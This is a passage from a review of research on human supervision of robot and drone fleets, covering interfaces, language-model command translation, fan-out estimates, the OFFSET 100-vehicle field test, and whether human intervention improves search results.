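Switching between these modes can cause mode error, in which the operator misjudges a drone's mode and the drone does something unexpected. FleetScape therefore allows only one drone to be flown manually at a time and marks it in yellow on both maps. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler.

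Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, tested the system with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. In seven-minute missions they inspected 18 surfaces on five buildings while dealing with positioning failures and collision warnings. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The answers measured situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

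| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (score out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (score out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, pilots kept a fairly good overview of the mission but knew less about individual drones. They changed routes to speed up the inspection when they had five drones, but with 15, most relied on the autopilot and waited for alerts. Each drone also covered fewer points on average in the larger fleet, perhaps partly because there were few left to cover, as the 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 available.

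The study did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so it cannot show that the 3D model improved awareness. It was also a small test of a planned inspection with reliable communication. Pilots had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded areas. One pilot confused the scanned surfaces with the planned inspection points and became unsure what the drones were doing.

### Language models as translators

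An operator can speak an order instead of finding the right button, but software then has to turn the order into commands the robots can carry out. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can interpret orders worded in different ways. Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025) built *SwarmChat* to do this for three small wheeled robots. The user enters keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the system offers four possible orders. The user picks one or writes another, then chooses which robot receives it.

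SwarmChat uses fixed rules, not a language model, to identify the intention behind the keywords, and these rules can get it wrong. In one of the system's own test cases, they classified "run right" as a patrol. Eumi and colleagues had not yet run a large user study. SwarmChat sends each order to one chosen robot, so it does little to reduce the effort of commanding a large group.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a system for commanding drones by voice misreads speech. One program transcribes the order, and a small language model turns it into four items: the action, the drone or team, any details and a confidence score. The model only translates the order, and separate planning software assigns the work. The researchers tested the system on generated spoken commands in 11 regional accents,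 with and without added noise.

| Correctly identified (%) | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 91.5 | 84.6 |
| Drone or team | 75.4 | 70.4 |
| Both | 70.5 | 62.9 |

These figures include a step that corrects errors such as "drone too" for "drone two". Without it, the system got both items right in 50.6% of cases with clean audio and 42.5% with noise. Even with it, the system misread about three orders in ten under good conditions, mostly by getting the drone or team wrong. The test was deliberately hard, because some commands didn't name a recipient.

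For a whole mission, the model must also break a goal into tasks. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) report success in 87.5% of missions with three real ground robots and a drone in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*. Longer missions are harder. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* that the text the model must read keeps growing, its reasoning gets worse as robots and targets accumulate, and it stops actively monitoring an area after searching it once. They give the model a fresh summary of the situation each time, including how old each observation is.

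*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) constrains the language model with formal rules about which tasks must come before others, such as putting out a fire before rescuing someone behind it. Software works out which sequences are allowed, the language model drafts the steps, and an optimiser assigns them to robots. The operator can check or change the plan along the way.

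In simulated accidents at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots of five types. The system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. It also adapted when a plan's assumptions failed. In one case, robots searched for two minutes for a metal mesh to smother a gas fire, then switched to water when they could not find one. The researchers report similar results with a real mixed fleet. The rules guarantee the order of tasks but cannot ensure that the robots have recognised the scene correctly, and most of the operator's inputs concerned what the robots had seen.

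### Catching a misread order, and the time it takes

The simplest check is to show operators an order before they send it. CSIRO's screen previewed each new task with a map marker showing its type and location. For longer plans, *FLEET* (2025) produces a task diagram and a schedule that the operator can inspect. *SHRIMP* (2026) breaks a plan into basic steps and simulates it first. Users in its study felt more in control and found the system more transparent, but this does not establish that they caught more errors.

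*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that a language model can turn identical instructions into different swarm behaviour. Checking the plan is therefore safer than relying on wording that worked before.

Checking also takes time. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' simulation, drafting the steps for a task took an average of 18 seconds, including the operator's part, and the mean reaction time per task was 30 seconds. The operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. That was far fewer than with rival systems, but it left little time for anything else. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robotics experience compared recordings of different control systems. They liked the language-model system less on complex tasks, where its delays were longer.

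Ameri and colleagues try to save time by having their system check with the operator only when necessary. It carries out an order if its confidence is high, asks for confirmation if its confidence is moderate, and asks the operator to repeat the order if its confidence is low. Any correction to the transcript lowers the confidence score by at least 0.1. They warn that too many prompts would make the system unusable and too few would let errors through, especially since the model that produces the score may also have misread the order.

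Critical orders, including an abort, always need confirmation. This prevents the mission from ending when "report" is misheard as "abort", but it also means that after a real abort order the drones carry on until the confirmation arrives.

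## How many robots can one person supervise?

Broad orders and good screens reduce the work of supervising each robot, but every robot still needs occasional attention. Researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many robots one person can supervise, but the estimates tend to be too high, partly because robots often need help at the same time. The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, where a trained commander with a supporting crew sent out about 100 vehicles in one shift, some of them simulated.

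### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich draw a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls after the operator turns to something else. Their example is a robot that drives in a given direction until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time ends when the curve drops below the lowest acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

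Suppose that a robot works alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The whole cycle lasts 300 seconds, and the robot occupies the operator for a tenth of it. The operator can therefore fit ten such robots into one cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (270 + 30) / 30 = 10

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working at an acceptable level. It depends partly on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without the person's attention. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to 1.

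Either doubling the neglect time to 540 seconds or halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19. But changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Designers can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, which is of little use in a search for survivors.

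### When several robots need help at once

A fan-out of ten holds only if the robots need help in turn, one every 30 seconds. If all ten stop together, the operator reaches the last one after 9 × 30 = 270 seconds, which is as long as it normally works alone. The average wait across the ten is 135 seconds.

Random variation alone is enough to cause queues. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, following an exponential distribution, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 60 seconds each time a robot needs help. On average, about 7.5 robots are working unattended, instead of nine. The operator is still idle 17% of the time, because spare time in quiet periods can't be used to handle requests that arrive later.

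A low average load can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would together take up only 8.5 to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The estimate is based on tests with single robots, and the paper adds that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

The longest acceptable wait gives a stricter limit. If no robot may wait more than a minute, even when all of them stop together, an operator who needs 30 seconds for each can supervise only three. This is a realistic concern in a hazardous place, because robots that share a radio network, a software fault or a patch of smoke are likely to get into trouble together.

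### Switching costs and robots that depend on each other

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, cites two extensions of the formula. One adds waiting time and performance measures, and the other adds a penalty for switching between robots and allows for different types of robot.

Switching takes time because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts:

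1. The operator checks all the robots and picks the one that needs attention next.
2. The operator recalls that robot's goal and its problems.
3. The operator works out what to do.
4. The operator enters the command.

In their experience, entering the command takes only a small part of the time, so a screen that makes a robot's situation obvious helps more than a faster joystick or menu.

If recalling the situation adds 10 seconds to the 30 in the example, fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75. Checking the team also takes longer as the team grows. If each robot after the first adds three seconds to the original 30, an operator with ten robots needs 57 seconds for each one, and the formula gives a fan-out of 5.7. Under this assumption, one operator can supervise at most six robots.

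The formula also treats each robot's job as separate. If three robots are carrying a beam and one stops, the other two must stop too, so a one-minute wait loses three minutes of robot work. A stopped relay may cut off every robot beyond it. But close coordination can also save effort. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* gives the example of a whole formation following one lead robot.

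More robots do not always get more done, even if the operator can handle them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a task with two targets needs no more than two robots, and that robots starting in one corner get in each other's way. Robots also got in each other's way in CCAST's crowded launch area.

Whetten and colleagues tested whether keeping as many robots busy as possible improves performance. They had 48 people direct simulated robots in a search for explosives, with 16 people working alone and 32 in pairs. In the simpler version, with six robots and five buildings, people working alone kept 3.5 robots active on average, and each member of a pair kept 2.2 active. People working alone found 5 bombs on average, and pairs found 3.6 per person. This difference was not statistically significant, but with eight single operators and eight pairs in this version, the test could easily have missed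 a real difference.

In the harder version, which added eight mine-clearing robots, members of pairs answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions and reported less mental effort. An operator who is not fully occupied has attention left for unexpected events, and aiming for maximum fan-out would remove that spare attention.

### How long the operator trusts a robot

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than people allowed in practice. Recordings showed that users redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end. Users also assigned short errands because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems alone. Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

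In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

If a robot can work alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise ten. An operator who trusts each robot alone for only 120 seconds shortens the cycle to 150 seconds and can supervise only five. Too much trust leaves robots idle. If an operator with ten robots returns to each one after 400 seconds, every robot is idle for 130 seconds of each 430-second cycle, and only seven are working on average.

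Perkins and colleagues predicted that the two most common older models would overestimate fan-out. In their study, both did, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second test with less predictable conditions. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports the same advantage across three experiments.

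*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation for measuring these quantities. Players send robots to fetch keys and open locks in a virtual escape room. They deal with one robot at a time and estimate how long it will keep working, while the program records how many robots are active each second. In the first version, the robots travel in straight lines with no obstacles, so their true neglect time is easy to calculate. This would be much harder among rubble, where nobody knows in advance how long a robot can work unattended.

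Operators also differ in when they step in. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced people waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts then guided the robot away from the obstacle, but others often placed waypoints badly and caused detours. Training may therefore let one person supervise more robots without any change to the robots.

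One person can also supervise more robots by giving orders to groups. But Perkins found that this makes individual robots harder to observe and direct, which is a problem when one robot in a group gets stuck.

When Xu and colleagues tested the mixed-reality table, the times they measured gave a fan-out of 10.6, which is the estimated number of drones one pilot can keep busy. They treat this as an upper limit, because delays and poor video would lengthen interactions outside a simulator, and they consider five to ten drones practical. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable in real life and ten would be "pushing it". The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition dropped sharply between five and ten drones, so a pilot may lose track of them well before reaching the fan-out figure.

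### A field test with about 100 vehicles

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of CCAST's commanders during OFFSET's last field experiment and concluded emphatically that one person can.

The commander stood in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a 3D model of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge or shrink. Vehicles carrying out the same tactic appeared in the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route. Side panels listed the tactics in progress and the known threats, and a synthetic voice announced failed tactics.

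The team wrote a mission plan before each shift, and the commander released it in stages, so one click could send out dozens of vehicles. Selecting particular vehicles by hand took far more effort.

Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. During 12 shifts they wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, neural networks estimated mental, physical, speech and hearing workload from the latest 30 seconds of data. The researchers combined these estimates and a figure for visual workload into a workload score from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

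Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload, or 3.1%. Adams and colleagues print 3.19%, which is the result of dividing by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range instead of by the total. There was some overload in eight of the 12 shifts. It did not follow the number of vehicles, as a selection of the shifts shows:

| Shift (November 2021) | Commander measured | Real vehicles available | Simulated vehicles available | Estimates in overload (%) |
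|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | First | 0 | 80 | 0.9 |
| 11th, 15:00 | First | 0 | 26 | 9.5 |
| 13th, 14:30 | First | 74 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 16th, 10:00 | Second | 91 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 17th, 12:00 | Second | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1 |
| 18th, 10:00 | Second | 27 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 18th, 13:30 | First, sharing command with the second | 140 | 50 | 0 |

Rain kept the team indoors on the 11th, so it used only simulated vehicles. The first commander went into overload about ten times as often with 26 vehicles as with 80 two hours earlier. The commander's tasks evidently affected overload more than the number of vehicles did.

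### Congestion in front of visitors

DARPA's guests watched the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November, and the team wanted to send out all 91 real vehicles at once. At 10:00 the second commander launched a plan with eight tactics. Many vehicles blocked each other as they left the launch area.

Commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to find a new route, but with guests watching, this commander stepped in early and issued new orders to clear the area. One available order was "Nudge", which makes a blocked drone climb before it plans again. Simulated enemies also disabled many vehicles soon after launch, and disabled drones flew back to the start. The workload estimate peaked at 70.2 at 10:07, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning drones had finished or been disabled.

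In those 35 minutes, 74 real vehicles flew or drove, and 70 of 432 workload estimates (16.2%) indicated overload. The share fell to 4.7% after the guests left. But the longest overload of the shift, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after their departure, while the commander was counting how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

Stress probably raised some of these estimates, an effect Adams and colleagues acknowledge. The commander rated their stress at 83.5 out of 100 for the first 20 minutes, and stress raises heart rate and breathing. At 10:00 the physical workload estimate was 61, although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. The commander also rated overall workload during the visit at 32 to 46, much lower than the estimates. The 16.2% figure is therefore evidence that the half hour was demanding, but not an exact measure of how much of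 it was too demanding.

### Network failure and falling drones

The next day, there were gusts of 28 miles per hour and the cellular network kept failing. Every time the network restarted, the crew also had to restart all the vehicles and the dispatcher. The team had planned to use 118 real vehicles, but for the first hour and a half it could do little more than test two drones and practise with simulated ones.

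The longest overload in the study came during this trouble and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, from 12:44 to 12:48. The main fleet was still on the ground. The second commander was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing, while the crew restarted it with 30 simulated vehicles. The fan-out formula cannot account for this overload because it includes only the time that robots need, not the time that a broken network takes up.

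The team started again at 13:30 with 81 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, but the display received no telemetry, the data on the vehicles' positions and condition. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began to fall. The researchers think the wind probably tilted them beyond their configured limits, though they do not rule out a faulty setting or a hardware failure.

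Colleagues urged the commander to recall the drones, but the commander could not do so until the telemetry returned. The recall began at 13:37, about six minutes after launch. Workload rose during those minutes, but a less busy commander could not have sent the order sooner. The drones needed their own rule for landing or turning back in dangerous wind.

The first commander described a similar problem in an interview after the experiment. At times the telemetry was at least half a minute out of date, and the commanders assigned vehicles without knowing their locations. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The commander also felt overloaded when the automatic selection of vehicles could not be trusted. In one shift, automatic selection might have launched real drones while crew members were standing among them, so the commander had to select simulated drones one by one.

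### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

The study shows that a well-trained commander can launch and redirect a very large fleet with a few orders, in bad weather and with unreliable equipment. This is impressive evidence that no laboratory study could have provided, but the figure of 100 needs several qualifications.

The shift on 16 November comes closest to it. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all were active at once. The simulated vehicles were also easier to command because they always carried out their orders and could not block each other.

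A fair count of the people per robot would have to include the whole crew, not just the commander. Crew members changed batteries, watched for dangers in the field and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. Another person ran the dispatcher. A team leader made many of the decisions, telling the commander which plans and tactics to use. Both commanders said that talking to these colleagues added to their workload.

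The largest shift, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders, one for the west of the area and one for the east. Together they sent out 110 different vehicles. The researchers measured only the first commander, who never went into overload. The log of orders was also incomplete. The second commander found shared command more demanding because each had to tell the other about actions near the boundary.

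The workload measurements also have gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took an average value for visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Because the job consists largely of watching a display, using an average could hide moments when the supervisor had too much to see. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Speech data were missing from several shifts. The thousands of estimates come from only two people, both of whom had inside knowledge of the system.

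Even a perfect measure of workload would leave out situation awareness. A commander can be unhurried while looking at vehicle positions that are half a minute old. Adams and colleagues did not pause the mission to ask the commander where the vehicles were or what would happen next, as Xu and colleagues did with their pilots. They also did not compare mission results with those of a smaller fleet, so the study cannot show whether the commander used 100 vehicles better than 50.

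*GURU* (2026) repeats the earlier claim that one person could supervise 100 mixed robots, but warns that their workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

### When robots join or drop out

Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed, but real teams lose robots and receive replacements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the operator. They showed participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours, flying across a map as a flock. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. Participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

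The researchers ran two online studies. In the first, 16 people watched flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared each result with those for clips that came after a flock of the same size.

| Change from the previous clip | Reported workload | Accuracy |
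|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 drones more | Same or lower | No clear effect |
| 2 or 4 drones fewer | Same or generally higher | No clear effect |
| 8 or 12 drones more | No clear effect | Lower |
| 8 or 12 drones fewer | No clear effect | Higher |

After a small reduction in flock size, people still felt some of the effort of the larger flock, and after a small increase they seemed to benefit from having started with an easier one. These effects on workload disappeared with larger changes. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big jump makes people start afresh, and they count this as support for their third hypothesis. But that hypothesis, as first worded, predicted that bigger jumps would affect workload more, and the ratings showed the opposite.

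The results suggest that an operator may not recover as soon as a few robots drop out. They are weak evidence about commanding a real team, because the participants gave no orders and software would normally report a missing drone. Losing a robot can also create work, as it did on 16 November, when the commander had to find out which vehicles were left.

### Choosing a team size

No single number fits every team. Whetten and colleagues cite cases ranging from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. *HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which two people typically supervise 12 robots. One takes over by remote control when a robot is about to fail, while the other watches on site and resets the robots. Six robots per person is possible partly because someone can walk over to a robot, which a hazardous environment rules out.

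The number of robots one person can supervise depends on the task, how much the robots can do alone and how many need help at once. How long a robot can safely wait for help can matter more than how much attention it needs on average. Suppose again that an operator needs 30 seconds to help one robot. If ground robots can safely wait ten minutes, the operator can reach 21 of them in time even if they all stop at once. If drones have two minutes of battery left, the operator can reach only five. These figures allow no time for reviewing the robots' decisions, and they assume a working link. If the network fails, the operator cannot help any robot, so each one must be able to stop or land safely by itself.

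## Does a human supervisor improve the result?

In a field comparison with expert operators, robot teams directed by a person found about a tenth more objects than teams exploring by themselves. The operator helped most when a route was blocked or time was short. On an easy course, the robots did just as well alone. Some interventions have damaged robots or wasted time.

### Four cave runs

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, by Nicole Robinson and colleagues at Monash University and CSIRO, covers 16 missions in two parts. One part looks back at four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland, which Team CSIRO Data61 organised for itself after DARPA cancelled its cave contest. The researchers replayed the logs to see when the operator had intervened.

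Over the four hours, the operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes, or 3.6% of the time, to send them to new areas. The teams found 16 of 44 objects. The robots detected 14 of these, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map. Every run scored four points, including the one in which the robots travelled least. There were no unsupervised runs for comparison, so the researchers could not tell from the logs what the operator had added. But so little intervention suggested that the robots might manage alone, and the researchers designed an experiment to test this.

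### Twelve controlled runs

The experiment took place over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. Each day the team laid out a new course with fences, barriers and barrels, and hid 16 objects in it. Most runs used two tracked robots and one legged robot, and each lasted 30 minutes.

In six runs, the operator could direct the robots in any way. The robots spent 70% of the time in these runs in directed autonomy, and the operator drove them by hand for about two minutes per run. In the other six runs, the operator started the robots exploring and then had to leave them alone.

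| Result over six runs | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled (metres) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to the first detection (min:s) | 2:24 | 3:02 |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review (min:s) | 1:43 | 1:08 |
| Average time from review to submission (min:s) | 1:41 | 0:31 |

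The directed teams found 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground. (The paper's percentages are slightly lower because it divides by the average of the two conditions.) However, they took about 1 minute 45 seconds longer to get each detection reviewed and submitted. In a real rescue, that would delay news of a survivor, although the researchers had not asked the operators to review quickly. The operators also reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they directed the robots, but did not rate their own performance higher.

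The benefit varied widely between runs. In the first pair, the directed team reached 15 objects eleven and a half minutes before the autonomous one. In the last pair, the autonomous team found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the directed one. All four teams on the third day covered the same amount of ground.

### What the comparison can show

A person checked the robots' detections in all 12 runs, because the detectors raised too many false alarms to work unchecked. The experiment measures the value of directing the robots and provides little evidence about teams with no human judgement. The checking also differed between conditions. In the autonomous runs, the operator could accept or reject a report but not correct a wrong label or position. In one directed run, an operator made such a correction on the map and scored a point that the robots would have missed. Some of the nine-object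 difference may therefore come from better checking. An autonomous team identified two more of the nine objects just after time ran out.

Only two people operated the robots, each with about 100 hours of experience with the system. They always did the directed run first, then the autonomous run on the same course. By the second run, the operator had already seen the objects, which would make them easier to recognise in the robots' pictures. This order may explain part of the difference in review time and workload.

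The operator may have been more useful at this site than they would be in a mine. One operator said that the exploration software was not designed for the outdoors, where it detects "gigantic frontiers" and gets stuck trying to explore them. The team had also placed radio relays on the course beforehand, so the operator could usually contact a robot that needed help.

There were too few safety events to show whether human direction made the robots safer. Robinson and colleagues calculate one event per 563 minutes of robot time with direction and one per 371 without, a reduction of 34%. But each condition had only 19 robots running for 30 minutes, or 570 minutes in total, so the intervals should be about 285 minutes (two events) and 190 minutes (three events). One more fall in a directed run would have made the counts equal. A safety observer also followed every robot, ready to stop it, which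 nobody could do in a collapsed building. One operator said that knowing the observers were there made the job less stressful.

### Fourteen minutes in a competition run

Team MARBLE came third in the final of the Subterranean Challenge with four robots, finding 18 of 40 objects. Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, list every time the supervisor stepped in during the 60-minute run, apart from the manual launches:

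| Purpose | Duration (seconds) | Successful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave passage | 240 | Yes |
| Enter a foggy tunnel | 598 | Yes |
| Turn a robot away from the course exit | 24 | Yes |
| Walk a robot down stairs | 200 | No |
| Turn another robot away from the exit | 21 | Yes |

The narrow passage and the fog account for 14 minutes, and the area the team had mapped grew markedly after both.

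The robot could fit through the narrow passage, but its software did not plan a route through it. Before the run, the engineers had set the planner to treat the robot as wider than it was, to reduce the risk of a fall. The supervisor could see from the map that the passage was near the start of a corridor, so there was probably more cave behind it. In the fog, the planner could find a route, but it calculated that the robot would map too little new space to make the route worth taking. The supervisor knew that the search had stalled, that this robot had little else to explore, and that the others could carry on if it got lost.

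In both cases the supervisor took a risk that the engineers had ruled out in advance, and it worked. Software could take the same risk if it could estimate how much the rest of the mission would benefit, and Biggie and Heckman propose research towards making such estimates.

They also compare the run with a simulated one on the same course without a supervisor. The real team explored much more of the tunnel and cave sections and about as much of the urban section. This is weak evidence for the supervisor's value, because the simulator may differ from the real course in many other ways. The best evidence is that the map grew after the two interventions, though nobody can know whether the robots would have found another way forward.

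The 14 minutes also left the supervisor with less attention for the other three robots and the incoming pictures. The supervisor overlooked three objects in those pictures.

### When intervention helps

Blocked routes were also a common reason for the operator to step in during the Brisbane experiment. On the second day's course, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots in one autonomous run got stuck there and missed ground that the directed team reached with the operator's help. One robot squeezed past a chair in a passage, but the software then generated no task on the other side. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would have got it moving again. In the other pair of runs on that course, the autonomous team covered about as much ground as the directed one, so the robots did not always need help there.

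Operators also set priorities using knowledge that the robots lacked. They could see that a whole branch of the course remained unsearched while robots searched corners near the entrance. In one autonomous run, part of a tunnel went unexplored. The operator believed this happened because the remaining robot was working through small gaps and did not register the larger area it had missed. Operators also chose which type of robot to send where, preferring legged robots for the tunnel, and kept robots away from a playground where they might fall.

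Time pressure made manual driving more attractive. The robots slowed down to plan, and the software limited their speed when they strayed from their path. An operator with a good radio link could drive them at full speed. One operator took over near the end of a run because a legged robot had fallen and a tracked robot was making slow progress. When asked what prompted such decisions, the operator mentioned "panic" and knowing that there were still objects to find.

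A human supervisor can help without giving constant direction. In *I call shotgun!*, an earlier experiment with more than 100 novices using a single search robot, people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

### When intervention does harm

One of CSIRO's operators recalled a cave run, outside the experiment, in which the operators did not trust the robots to handle the terrain and took over manually. The robots rolled over and were damaged. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how operators can cause an accident by taking over to prevent one. A person looking at delayed camera images may judge the slope less accurately than the robot's own controller.

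The same operator later watched robots get through a tight doorway without help and said that taking over would probably have done more damage. The other operator admitted that mood affected the urge to intervene. After a morning of technical trouble, this operator wanted to intervene more often, but could not say whether the cause was a harder course or "that sort of temperament".

Taking over one robot also leaves the others without a supervisor. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one operator said. In a study by Yadav and colleagues, participants used a helper robot to herd simulated swarm members. When they steered it by joystick, the results depended heavily on how well the swarm held together, and they had to keep planning the helper's path and adjusting how hard it pushed.

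Interventions by people with little experience may not improve a robot's performance. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each system by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward from there. The robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone when experienced or intermediate participants intervened, but not when novices did.

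In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the run, when it went back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake.

Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while intermediate participants gave 4.2. Only 19 people answered this question, five of them experts, but the pattern suggests that a new operator on a rescue team may feel sure about an intervention without being a good judge of it.

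### A simulation in which intervention fails by design

In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) reach a much more negative conclusion from a simulation of robots dismantling a nuclear site. They recommend avoiding human intervention where possible. This result depends on how they define "intervention".

In their model, a robot's chance of failing a task is

F = (D + T) / 200,

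where D is the radiation dose the robot has accumulated and T is the difficulty of the task, each up to 100. A robot with a dose of 20 and a task of difficulty 60 has a 40% chance of failing. Under "collaboration", the operator takes over a robot to do the task it already has, and the model divides the difficulty by three. The chance of failure in the example then falls to 20%. Under "intervention", the operator takes the robot away for some other purpose. Its task always fails, and the software must give it to another robot.

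The model therefore guarantees that collaboration helps and intervention hurts, whatever the operator's skill. It also leaves out the operator's workload and any useful work the borrowed robot might do. It cannot show whether a person should redirect a robot that is stuck or has chosen a poor route.

Borrowing a robot reduces the number of completed requests much more in a small team than in a larger one, at least when the larger team has spare robots with the right abilities. With four robots and a central planner, intervention reduced the number from 5.85 to 3.85 out of a possible seven. With ten robots, it fell only from 6.45 to 6.20, because other robots could take on the abandoned tasks.

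### Letting the robot ask for help

If the benefit of human supervision depends on timing, a robot that requests help at the right moment could save the operator from watching for that moment. One of the operators in Brisbane wanted something like this, because a robot with a faulty motor gave no warning and the operator noticed the fault only when checking that robot again.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that decides when to alert the operator. During training in simulation, the policy also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. After training, it alerted the operator mostly when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone, and more often when it predicted that help would work.

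The researchers tested the policy on a real legged robot with 20 people, most of them novices. Each person supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while checking pictures of possible finds. One session had no alerts, and in another the robot sent an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
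|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help (%) | – | 47 | 63 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 19% more than without alerts, and people found the work less demanding. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations in simulation, each with and without help from a model of human operators. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so it was not simply recovering by itself after each alert.

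This is good evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one robot in one place. The researchers leave to future work the study of teams, where the operator would have to divide attention among several robots.

Stepping in may be stressful even when the timing is right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured heart rate and skin conductance in 18 volunteers who directed a swarm with the help of a language model. The readings stayed fairly steady while plans worked and indicated more stress when a plan failed and the person had to step in. One of CSIRO's operators said that stress made their own performance worse. If stress does impair supervisors, they may perform worst when their intervention matters most.

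### Trust that comes from watching

The Brisbane operators said they had trusted the robots too little at first. After watching the autonomous runs, they said the robots were more capable than they had assumed. One said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene", and suggested that new operators start by watching the robots work alone. The study did not test whether the two operators intervened less afterwards.

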